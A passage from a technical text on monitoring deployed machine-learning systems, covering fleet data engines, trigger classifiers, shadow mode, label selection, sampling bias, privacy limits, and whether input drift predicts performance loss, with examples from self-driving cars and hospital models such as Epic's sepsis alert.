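Hospitals can partly solve the problem by running the model silently for a trial period, so that doctors don't see its warnings and the outcomes reflect ordinary care. Withholding a random share of the warnings later would give a similar comparison, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe the warnings save lives. A hospital can also record which patients received extra care, or check whether fewer patients deteriorate overall. The overall rate is closer to what matters to the hospital, but other changes in care also affect it.

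The problem is much smaller for a stop-sign detector, because what the vehicle does next doesn't change whether a frame contains a stop sign. It arises again when engineers use braking or collisions as the outcome. If a driver brakes after a collision warning, the absence of a crash doesn't show that the warning was false. Engineers can avoid this by labelling the recorded scene instead, for example by marking whether a pedestrian was in the vehicle's path when the warning sounded.

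## The view that deployed systems should keep supplying new data

An audit can show that a detector misses too many stop signs, but developers need pictures of signs like the ones it missed to fix the problem. Engineers who hold the fourth view want deployed systems to supply such examples continuously. The car industry calls this a data engine or data flywheel. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a loop in which software finds likely mistakes in production, people or models label those cases, developers retrain the model on the enlarged dataset, and the manufacturer installs the new version in the vehicles.

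The main argument for a data engine is that rare situations are too numerous to list in advance. Hawkins's 1,728 combinations of conditions didn't include snow on the sign. Even a complete list would not provide images of those situations. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles, a test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it about once in 1,000 days. According to Tesla, owners in the US drive its cars manually for more than 30 billion miles a year, so they would encounter it about eight times a day.

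A formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good roughly estimates the chance that the next example will be of a kind not yet in a collection. Suppose people sort 10,000 randomly chosen clips by the kind of situation they show, and 400 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next clip shows a new kind is then about 400/10,000, or 4%. If 2,000 kinds appear exactly once in 100,000 clips, the chance is still about 2%. Ten times as much data can therefore reduce the chance of a new kind by only half, although the estimates depend on how finely people sort the clips.

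### From a trigger to a labelled clip

Tesla used its fleet to find unusual stop signs. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020), its cars looked for stop signs and likely stop signs and sent back the data, which produced a sample of about 10,000 images. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports tens of thousands of new examples.

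It isn't obvious how a car can find signs that its own detector handles badly. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, proposed a solution in a patent filed in 2019. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes a small additional program called a trigger classifier:

1. Engineers gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of what they want, such as stop signs behind branches, along with images that don't show it.
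2. They run these images through the network that the cars already use and take the numbers from one of its inner layers, for instance the second to last. They train a small classifier on those numbers.
3. They send the classifier to the cars over the air. It doesn't change the driving software, so the cars can start collecting within minutes.
4. In each car, the classifier gives the camera data a score. The car keeps the data if the score passes a threshold and other conditions hold, such as a certain location or a driver-assistance feature that has just switched off. A further rule may allow at most one recording every 30 minutes.
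5. The car uploads the recording with details such as the time, place and speed, and people review and label it.

The trigger needs little extra computation because its classifier reads the outputs of inner layers that the network has already computed. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries, and one stressed how little computing power a car can spare for monitoring. But the trigger also shares the network's weaknesses. If the inner layers have discarded the detail that distinguishes a faded stop sign from a red advertisement, the classifier can't recover it.

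Once engineers have one interesting clip, they look for similar ones, either by sending out a new trigger or by searching the recordings they already hold. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a selection system that filters recordings by map data and by embeddings that represent images and text in the same way. An engineer can type "stop sign behind a branch" and get the images whose embeddings are closest to that phrase.

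Models now do much of the labelling. A labelling model can outperform the one in the car because it can be much larger and can use frames from later in the clip. A sign that is a red smudge at 80 metres is easy to read at 15, and software can then apply that label to the earlier frames. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes this approach, in which algorithms create correct labels by combining sensor data across space and time. People still need to check the results, and Abbaspour and colleagues warn that labelling models make unpredictable errors, which slows human review.

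### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new model receives the same live sensor data as the model in control, but its outputs don't affect the vehicle. Software compares the new model's outputs with the current model's, or with the driver's actions, and records the cases where they differ. *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, an article from the electronics distributor Arrow, gives the example of bicycles carried on cars. Tesla asked its fleet for more scenes with a bicycle on or near a car, and technicians labelled whether each scene showed a cyclist's bicycle, one mounted on a car, or neither. Tesla could then retrain the network and run it in shadow mode to look for remaining problems.

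Labelling only the frames on which two models disagree is an efficient way to compare them. Suppose two stop-sign detectors each give a yes or no for 100,000 frames. The current one is wrong on 3,000 frames and the new one on 2,000, including 1,500 that both get wrong. They therefore disagree on 2,000 frames, 1,500 where only the current detector is wrong and 500 where only the new one is. By labelling those 2,000, engineers learn that the new detector corrects 1,500 errors and introduces 500, so it makes 1,000 fewer errors overall. They don't need labels for the other 98,000 frames, because on each of those the detectors are either both right or both wrong.

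But those 98,000 frames include the 1,500 shared errors, which comparing the models does not reveal because their outputs agree. Two models trained on largely the same data will probably share many errors, so shadow mode is a better measure of improvement than of safety.

Shadow mode also works better for perception than for driving decisions. If the new model would have braked a second earlier, the recording shows only what happened without the earlier braking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes the same objection to replaying recorded drives, in which other traffic can't react to changes in the software's driving. Waymo therefore relies on simulations in which other road users respond.

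### Practice at Tesla, Waymo and Rivian

Tesla's cars mostly belong to customers, which limits what the company can collect. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* rules out continuous recording and allows the company to receive two kinds of camera clip, each up to 30 seconds long. Cars record safety-event clips automatically after serious events such as a collision or an airbag deployment, and these clips carry the vehicle's identification number. Fleet-learning clips help train the software to recognise things like lane lines and street signs, and Tesla receives them only if the owner has agreed to share data. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists the same two kinds of clip for its driverless taxis.

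Mileage is therefore a poor measure of how much data a company has. The cars drive thirty billion miles, but only a tiny part of that distance can appear in 30-second clips. The mileage determines how often a trigger can fire.

Waymo runs its own taxi fleet, and its main source of data is driving without a human at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor behaviour. For each event it flags, Waymo generates a better alternative and uses that as training data, so the label is an improved manoeuvre instead of a box around an object. Waymo then tests the retrained driving model in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases the model only after a safety review. Waymo's later post adds feedback from riders and communities as a source of cases, and describes automatic labelling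 of the data the company extracts.

Waymo argues that nothing can replace experience of fully autonomous driving, because tests with human drivers and simulations don't expose the software to everything it encounters there. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for behaviour that a human driver would interrupt. Waymo also concedes that it can't find every edge case on the road.

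A more serious concern is that the Critic and the driving model come from the same foundation model. Waymo says that without a robust Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework", but two models with a common origin may overlook the same mistakes. Outside reports, such as the Austin school district's reports of cars passing its buses, are valuable because they don't depend on either model.

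Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, is building a similar loop with customers' cars. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, told Fortune (2025) that a "data policy" in the vehicles picks out important and interesting events. Rivian says that the cars send these events to its servers, where software organises and labels them. It plans to add lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, to future R2 models, partly so that customers' cars can supply ground truth. A lidar reading can show how far away an object in a camera image was, without anyone labelling it. Waymo's two posts and Rivian's page describe how the loop works but don't report how much each round of collection reduces errors.

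### Choosing which items to label

Even short clips add up to far more than people can label. If three million cars each sent one clip a day and a person took five minutes to label it, the work would take 250,000 hours a day. Automatic labelling reduces this work, but someone still has to decide which clips need human attention.

Engineers can select the inputs on which the model is least certain. Labeling these is likely to improve the model, but many of the selected frames may be so blurred that people can't agree on them either. This method also misses inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Another method is to select novel inputs using the out-of-distribution scores described earlier. This can find unfamiliar objects, though many unfamiliar frames are harmless. Either method can select hundreds of nearly identical frames of one strange scene, so engineers also look for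 varied inputs.

Cost matters because some items take much longer to label than others. Answering a yes-or-no question about a stop sign may take seconds, while drawing boxes around every object in a crowded junction may take an hour. Abbaspour and colleagues cite savings of up to 33–36% in manual effort when a model proposes the outlines and people correct them. With a 35% saving, the same budget would cover about 50% more items.

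*Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of choosing which new images to label. The researchers trained a network to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from simulated camera images, starting with 300 images that had only space in the background. They then gave it 100 batches of 20 images. Some images had the Earth in the background or a lens flare, and a growing share of faulty pixels imitated an ageing camera. After each batch, the researchers used one of the selection methods to choose images to label, then retrained the network before the next batch.

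Their own method represents each image i by a list of numbers, gᵢ, that records how strongly each of the network's internal weights affects its output for that image. Two images with similar lists would teach the network similar things. The method gives each image a multiplier cᵢ, with at most k of them above zero, and tries to make this gap small:

‖Σ gᵢ − Σ cᵢgᵢ‖²

Suppose that two lens-flare images both have the list (3, 0) and an image of the Earth has (0, 2). The three lists add up to (6, 2). Choosing the two lists with the largest magnitudes would select both lens flares, and the model would learn nothing from the Earth image. The method can instead count one lens flare twice and the Earth image once, which also gives (6, 2), so the gap is zero with only two labels.

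On average, choosing the most uncertain images improved the network more than choosing the same number at random, and choosing for diversity improved it even more. With labels for about half of the images, the diversity method roughly matched the result of labelling all of them. When the researchers set the labelling limit at 75% of the images, the method selected no more than 60%.

This was a useful early result, but the conditions were favourable. The correct labels were available at once, whereas a real operator would have to wait for them. Halving the number of labels would help a satellite operator much more than a carmaker, which may be able to label only one frame in a million. The benchmark didn't test whether the ranking of the methods holds at such low labelling rates.

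A newer project, *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), uses real driving data to look for situations missing from a collection. Engineers from the self-driving company Nuro and researchers at Stanford start with camera recordings. Signals such as strong deceleration or a short distance to a collision mark interesting events, and software cuts a clip of about 10 seconds around each one. People label some of the clips using a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict from a large American study of human driving. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, learns from those labels and labels many more clips. Finally, the researchers train a small model to predict the same labels from numbers that the vehicle's software has already computed.

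With the small model, engineers can count how often each kind of conflict occurs in a large collection without much computation, then look for more examples of the scarce kinds. Yildiz and colleagues report that the model is highly accurate and needs much less computation, but point out that it can only be as good as the labels it learns from. The fixed list of 95 kinds is also a limit because the argument for data engines is that nobody can list every situation. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus without coming near anyone might not fit any of them.

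Without a list, it is hard to say what counts as variety. Practitioners told Heyn and colleagues that they could use runtime monitors to collect training data but had no good measure of variety to guide the search. One asked how much of the data should be in darkness, rain or snow. The design distribution would give those proportions for a reference sample, but a training set may need a higher proportion of rain than occurs on the road.

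### How a trigger distorts the record

A trigger that finds useful frames also changes the mix of the stored data. Suppose a fleet produces 1,000,000 frames, 10% of them in rain. Hard braking occurs in 2% of rain frames and 1% of dry ones. The cars store every frame with hard braking and a random 0.1% of the rest:

| Frames | Rain | Dry | Share in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
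| Stored because of hard braking | 2,000 | 9,000 | 18.2% |
| Stored at random from the rest | 98 | 891 | 9.9% |
| All stored | 2,098 | 9,891 | 17.5% |

An engineer who treated the stored frames as a representative sample would conclude that rain had become much more common, even though the weather hadn't changed. If the frames were independent, a test against the expected 10% would give a difference of 27 standard errors.

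The engineer can correct this by weighting each frame by the inverse of its chance of being stored. A braking frame was certain to be stored, so it counts once. Any other frame had a chance of one in 1,000, so it counts 1,000 times:

- rain: 2,000 × 1 + 98 × 1,000 = 100,000
- dry: 9,000 × 1 + 891 × 1,000 = 900,000

The share of rain is again 10%. The audit that labelled flagged frames more heavily corrected its miss rate on the same principle.

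The weights remove the bias, but the estimate is less precise than one from a simple random sample of 11,989 frames. Its standard error is about one percentage point, compared with 0.3 points for the simple random sample, because almost all of the total weight comes from the 989 randomly stored frames, whose mix varies by chance. The 11,000 braking frames add almost nothing to the estimate of how common rain is, but they are still worth having because a simple random sample of 11,989 frames would contain only about 130 with hard braking.

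Weighting cannot correct for frames that had no chance of being stored. If the cars kept only braking frames, the other 989,000 would be lost, including those in which the detector missed a stop sign and the car drove on without braking. That may be the detector's most dangerous error, and an uncertainty trigger would not record it either if the detector was confident that there was no sign. Karpathy's limit of one recording every 30 minutes can also exclude frames. If a car passes ten matching signs in 20 minutes and stores the first, it cannot store the other nine. The car could at least count the matches it skipped, so that engineers know how many there were.

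A manufacturer therefore needs a random baseline sample that doesn't depend on any trigger, and a record of its sampling rate. In the example, the baseline is the 0.1% of other frames. It is better suited to estimating how often common conditions and errors occur than to finding rare failures, which is the purpose of the triggers. If an error occurs once in 100,000 frames and causes no braking, a million frames contain about ten such errors, and the chance that the baseline includes even one is about 1%.

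### Bandwidth

Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists a clip as several megabytes. At 5 megabytes each, one clip a day from each of three million cars would total 15 terabytes a day. If each car instead uploaded an hour of video a day at the same quality, the total would be 1,800 terabytes. Test vehicles usually record much more per car. *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion*, by Khan, Somayaji and colleagues, reports that Rivian's test fleet alone produces terabytes a day.

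Satellites have much tighter limits. Banerjee and colleagues mention small onboard memories, intermittent contact with ground stations and short periods for sending data. A satellite may have to select which images to keep long before anyone on the ground can look at them, so a useful image can be permanently lost.

Technical limits can also bias the data. Tesla warns in its disclosure that low battery power or poor connectivity can restrict what it receives, and that a recording may not capture an entire event. If cars delete old clips when their storage is full, cars that spend weeks on remote roads without a connection will lose the most. The dataset will then have too few clips of remote roads, even if every trigger works. Engineers can detect this if each car sends a short log of every clip it recorded, including those it later deleted.

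### Privacy law and consent

Many street recordings are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because they show people, number plates and homes. When a car's owner agrees to share recordings, nobody has asked the pedestrians in them. In its *Autonomy Vehicle Public Filming Data Privacy Notice*, Rivian accepts legal responsibility, as data controller, for the data its own test vehicles record about pedestrians and other drivers.

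Removing names doesn't necessarily make a clip anonymous. Tesla states that fleet-learning clips are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. But according to Auto Dealer Today, a former employee told Reuters about a function that let labelling staff see on Google Maps where a recording was made. If a clip begins in a driveway, its location alone can be enough to identify the household. Yet engineers need some location data to check whether the collection covers all the regions where the cars drive.

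Privacy rules can also leave systematic gaps in the data. *Rivian Expands Autonomy Data Sharing Controls*, a post by the accessories retailer EV Sportline, reports that Rivian's cars used to block camera recording in the first and last three minutes of every drive. That would exclude 30% of a 20-minute trip and all of a five-minute one, including most of the parking and many of the residential streets. A software update replaced this rule with one that blocks recording near places the owner has saved, such as home or work. The new rule probably excludes less data, but driveways will still be missing. Weighting the remaining data can't restore them, so the manufacturer would have to film such places with its own vehicles or with volunteers.

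Consent can also skew the data. If car owners in cities are more likely to agree to share data than those in the countryside, rural roads will be underrepresented. Engineers can correct for this only if they know how much all the cars drive in each area and the owners who agree drive in similar conditions to their neighbours who don't.

Privacy rules can interfere with monitoring in hospitals. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can treat records as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, including any date related to a patient more precise than the year. Developers who receive scans in this form can still train a model on them, but they can't tell whether its errors began in the month the hospital replaced a scanner. The hospital can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identifying patients is very small, which may allow it to keep the month in the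 records. It can also do the monitoring itself and share only the results.

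## Does a change in inputs predict a loss of performance?

Engineers can compare inputs without labels, but safety requirements set limits on errors. The dispute between those who monitor inputs and those who track errors therefore depends largely on how often performance falls when the inputs change.

### What the arithmetic allows

Divide all frames into types, such as "clear, by day" or "sign half covered with snow". Let P(t) be the share of type t before release and Q(t) its share in the field. Let e(t) and e′(t) be the detector's error rates for that type before release and in the field. Then:

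change in overall error = Σ [Q(t) − P(t)] · e(t) + Σ Q(t) · [e′(t) − e(t)]

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of types, and the second is the effect of new error rates within each type. If the correct answers stay fixed and all frames of a type are equally hard, the second sum is zero. The first sum is nonzero only if the mix shifts, on balance, towards types with higher or lower error rates.

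Inputs can change substantially without any loss of performance. If a detector misses 3% of stop signs in both suburbs and cities, it will still miss 3% overall when the share of suburban frames rises from 30% to 60%. The population stability index for that change is 0.38, well above the usual threshold for a substantial change.

A small drift can do more damage. Suppose snow half covers the sign in 0.1% of stop-sign frames before release and in 3% afterwards. The detector misses 90% of the half-covered signs and 3% of the others. The index is just under 0.1, which counts as no substantial change, but the miss rate rises from 3.1% to 5.6%, above the 5% limit.

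Concept shift can cause a loss without drift. In the earlier example of the hand-held stop boards, every Q(t) still equals P(t), so the second sum accounts for the whole loss.

When the second sum is zero, the size of the drift limits the loss of performance. If V is half the sum of the absolute differences between Q(t) and P(t), the overall error rate can change by at most V times the gap between the highest and lowest e(t). *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, relates V to the classifier test. If the best possible classifier separates two equal-sized sets with accuracy a, then V = 2a − 1.

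In one of their simulated datasets, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave overwhelming evidence that the data differed (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁶), but a classifier was right only 53.1% of the time. If no classifier could do better, V would be 6.2%, and with error rates between 2% and 12%, the overall error rate could change by at most 0.6 percentage points. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so a trained classifier gives only a minimum for V.

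### COVID-19 in two sets of hospital data

Researchers could use the pandemic as a natural shift in inputs with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They compared samples of 500 images from separate periods, using both image features and the outputs of a classifier that looked for 14 conditions.

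Their monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the classifier's AUROC stayed about the same. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

This is a good natural example of drift without a measured loss, but a stable AUROC doesn't rule out harm. If a classifier's scores all rose by the same amount, its AUROC would stay the same while it flagged many more healthy patients. An average over 14 conditions can also hide a loss in one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average performance changed by less than 3%, but performance on some individual conditions was more sensitive. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have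 affected that software's accuracy too.

Their other simulations show that an alarm depends on the number of images and on which feature changes. With 4,000 images in each set, the monitor raised an alarm when they replaced 5% of one set with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients aged 65 and over, they had to replace 30%. Adding men triggered an alarm at 40% with 4,000 images, but never with 500. The AUROC hardly changed in most of these simulations, so the differences in sensitivity had little to do with loss of performance.

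*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and a monitor checked its outputs for shifts. Whether the monitor detected a shift during COVID-19 depended on the length of the window. It found none when the pandemic was treated as a single period, but with a 14-day moving window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

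The same monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After these changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third test, troponin, the monitor did not detect a shift. It did detect one when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones, where AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over but rose by 0.07 for younger patients.

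Subasri and colleagues provide some of the best clinical evidence that drift alarms can accompany real losses of performance. However, they mainly describe losses under shifts that their monitor detected, which doesn't show how many harmful shifts it would miss. They also replayed old records instead of monitoring a model in use. They report that updating the model during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44, which looks implausible. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the model without updates must have scored 0.56 or less, at best slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

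### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

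Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. If the patients who stayed away would never have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 953/6,634, or 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether those alerts were wrong. But even correct alerts can overload staff. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

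*From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test of the original version of the model at a large academic hospital, where it had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Comparing current inputs with recent ones would not reveal this problem, because a model can perform poorly from its first day at a hospital and its inputs can then stay the same for years.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Both versions scored the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain why the old one did worse. Epic had changed the type of model, and each health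 system had tuned the new version on its own records.

The sites still differed widely. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. The researchers also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the new version had no usable score for them in the first hour. The results provide little evidence about input monitoring because nobody measured drift, but they show why a hospital needs its own labelled cases.

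Older work suggests that even a long gap between training and use may reduce a model's performance only moderately. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

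### Drones and aerial images

Most researchers who test shift detectors for perception systems alter ordinary test images artificially, according to Ferreira and colleagues. Almansour and Tonguz's experiment with aerial photographs is more realistic because the shift was natural. On the photographs where their small network lost 14 percentage points of accuracy, a larger network lost only 7. On another collection, the two lost 9 and 5 points. The inputs changed in the same way for both networks, so the change alone can't determine the loss. But every network lost accuracy on both collections, so the experiment can't show whether an alarm separates harmful shifts from harmless ones.

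Signals from the model itself may be more informative. *DrIFT* (2024) presents a dataset for detecting drones in 14 settings that differ in features such as the background. A measure of the detector's uncertainty rose with the size of the shift, and detection scores tended to be lower where uncertainty was higher. This is encouraging for monitoring without labels, but a correlation across 14 chosen settings doesn't show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms on real flights.

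### Changes that the model ignores

Some changes in an embedding do not affect the network's outputs. For example, if an embedding consists of two numbers, a and b, and the output is a − b, adding 5 to both numbers changes the embedding but not the output.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the 1,024 internal numbers used by two public chest X-ray classifiers in ways that left all 18 outputs the same, apart from rounding errors. A drift test on a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on five of the outputs raised none. The alarms correctly detected a change in the internal numbers, but no patient would have received a different prediction.

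They then altered X-rays in ten ways, such as brightness, blur and rotation, each at three levels. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the test on outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised an alarm only 3% to 7% of the time.

To find out which signals predict a loss of performance, the researchers measured how much each alteration worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the true answer. They fitted a simple model to predict this loss using one classifier and nine kinds of alteration, then tested it on the other classifier and the tenth kind. The shift in the average predicted probability gave the best predictions, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average loss. Signals from the classifiers' internal numbers were no better than that guess.

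The order was reversed for losses in AUROC and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall). A test on internal numbers predicted these losses best, while the average probability did worse than guessing. Engineers therefore have to decide which loss matters before choosing a signal.

The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the minimum quality set in advance, so the researchers repeated the experiment with two better networks. Changes that left the outputs unchanged again set off only the test on internal numbers, but this time the signals from internal numbers predicted the Brier loss better than the simple guess did. The finding that inputs can change without harming performance therefore seems solid, though the ranking of signals seems unreliable.

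### Changes in the records, not the patients

The strongest recent evidence linking drift to performance comes from a US hospital that switched its diagnosis codes from one international catalogue, ICD-9, to the next, ICD-10. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions to the hospital from 2008 to 2019, a period that includes the switch. They trained a separate model for each year to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on every year.

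Comparing the inputs split the years into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Grouping the years by the share of deaths that one type of model caught gave almost the same split, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Models generally did best on years from the same period as their training data. Engineers who compared only the inputs would have had good reason to retest their model.

It is still a single event, and the evidence rests on 12 yearly groups. Two randomly chosen points for splitting 12 consecutive years in two would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The reported p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 don't account for the order of the years. The database also lacks exact dates, so some admissions are in the wrong year, although the researchers reached the same main conclusions with three-year groups. With yearly data, they couldn't show whether a drift alarm would have come before the loss.

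The way the hospital recorded its patients had changed more abruptly than the patients themselves. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why this distinction matters, using as its main example a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Suppose the records show a sudden fall in listening. The inputs can look identical whether people are listening less or a software fault has replaced some listening counts with zeros. If people really are listening less, more of them will leave, but if the fault is to blame, they will leave at the same rate as before and the model will misjudge them.

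Existing methods for estimating performance usually assume one kind of cause. Reweighting old labelled cases by the new mix of inputs suits a real change in behaviour. Optimal transport, which matches new records with old ones and borrows their labels, suits a software fault. The table shows how far each estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth on average:

| Actual cause | Assume no change | Reweight old cases | Optimal transport |
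|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate. Counterfactual model testing instead reproduces both on old data with known labels:

1. Engineers log how the software produced each input, for example whether it found a user's profile and how old the stored listening counts were.
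2. They compare these logs with those from the reference period to find faults, and copy the faults into the labelled reference data. If the user's age is now missing from 60% of records, they delete ages until 60% are missing there too, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. They compare inputs that the faults didn't affect, and weight the reference cases to match the current mix of users.
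4. They run the model on the altered, weighted data and check its answers against the known labels. The result is an estimate of current performance.
5. They repeat the test with one fault undone, to estimate how much a repair would help.

The makers of the stop-sign detector could similarly add the blur of a worn lens to labelled frames and give night frames more weight.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmark datasets and three time-ordered ones, into which they introduced faults. With missing values in the benchmarks, their estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But on loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1.

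They also simulated 12 weeks with five faults at the streaming service, where labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the software failed to find the profiles of many users, but repairing this would have helped little. A change in how it recorded payment types did more damage. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect this. The share of users who left had nearly doubled in a week. The fall in performance would have occurred even without the faults, and nobody has established its cause.

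The method assumes that users who look the same on the unaffected inputs still behave the same way, so it can't detect an unrecorded concept shift. The main tests also supplied a list of the faults, which engineers would have to find for themselves. All the datasets were tables of records, so how well the method works on camera images is unknown.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

People who monitor inputs can treat an alarm as a reason to collect labels, as Kore and colleagues recommend, without claiming that every drift is harmful. An alarm can also show that an audit is out of date. To adapt their example, suppose a hospital accepts at most 10% false alerts, and the rate is 8% for men and 20% for women. If 90% of patients are men, the overall rate is 9.2%. If the population changes to 90% women, the rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit that still samples 90 men and 10 women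 will keep reporting 9.2%. Lu and colleagues similarly point out that a new version of driving software may look safer in road tests only because it encountered easier traffic.

People who track errors can reply that a fresh random sample of current patients would fix the audit without a drift monitor. They can also point out that alarms went off in 97% of altered conditions, and that networks lost very different amounts of accuracy on the same photographs. On the present evidence, I agree with them that an alarm only weakly predicts a loss of performance, but it can still reduce the number of labels needed if it tells engineers when to check the model.

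None of these studies reports how long an input alarm preceded a measured loss of performance. To find out, a manufacturer could label a random sample of inputs every week for two years in each of ten regions, whether or not an alarm had gone off. It would choose the drift test, its threshold and the limit on errors before starting. The study would need 520,000 labels if each region's weekly sample had 500 frames, which is enough to detect a rise in misses from 3% to 6%. At 30 seconds each, the labelling would take about 4,300 hours.

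Labelling a stored frame doesn't change what the vehicles do, so engineers could replay the same two years under different rules for choosing which frames to label. One rule would spread a small number of labels evenly over the weeks. Another would save most of them for the weeks after a drift alarm. The better rule is the one under which engineers notice a harmful shift after fewer errors. If the alarms don't help them notice sooner with the same number of labels, the case for monitoring inputs is much weaker.

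The record would have to include quiet weeks, harmless shifts and changes in the correct answers, or the result would be biased towards one answer. It would also need enough harmful shifts. If there were only 20 and the alarms caught 16 of them, the estimated detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. A single manufacturer might not see even 20 in two years, so several would probably have to pool their records.

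## How should collected inputs change the datasets?

A recorded failure doesn't by itself show what is wrong with a dataset. Suppose a self-driving car brakes late at a junction on a winter evening. Snow covers half of the stop sign there, which is marked on the map. The detector should have found the sign in nearly every frame from 80 metres on, but missed it until the car was 25 metres away. A trigger saved ten seconds of video, and a person has confirmed the miss. Labelling the clip and adding it to the training set helps only if the detector failed because its training data had too few such signs. There are at least five possible causes, and most call for a different fix.

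### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response | More training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Other clips from this camera have the same blur, and other cars found the sign | Repair the camera and improve the check that rejects bad images | No |
| Input outside the ODD | The declared conditions exclude snow | Find out why the car was driving there, then improve the ODD monitor or widen the ODD | Only if the ODD becomes wider |
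| Condition missing from the data | Few or no training images show snow on a sign | Add the condition to the requirements and collect images | Yes |
| Condition present but not learned | The detector also misses snowy signs in its own training set | Change the model or the training method | Usually not |
| Wrong label or requirement | Labels contradict one another, or the requirement asks for something impossible in snow | Correct the label or renegotiate the requirement | Usually not |

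Engineers can rule out some causes by comparing the clip with other recordings of the same sign. If a second car detected the sign in the same snow, the first car's camera may be dirty or out of focus. If the first car detected the sign easily an hour before the snow fell, its camera is probably fine. Engineers can also remove the snow from the frames with image-editing software and run the detector again. If it finds the sign, the snow probably contributed to the miss, although the editing may also have changed the contrast.

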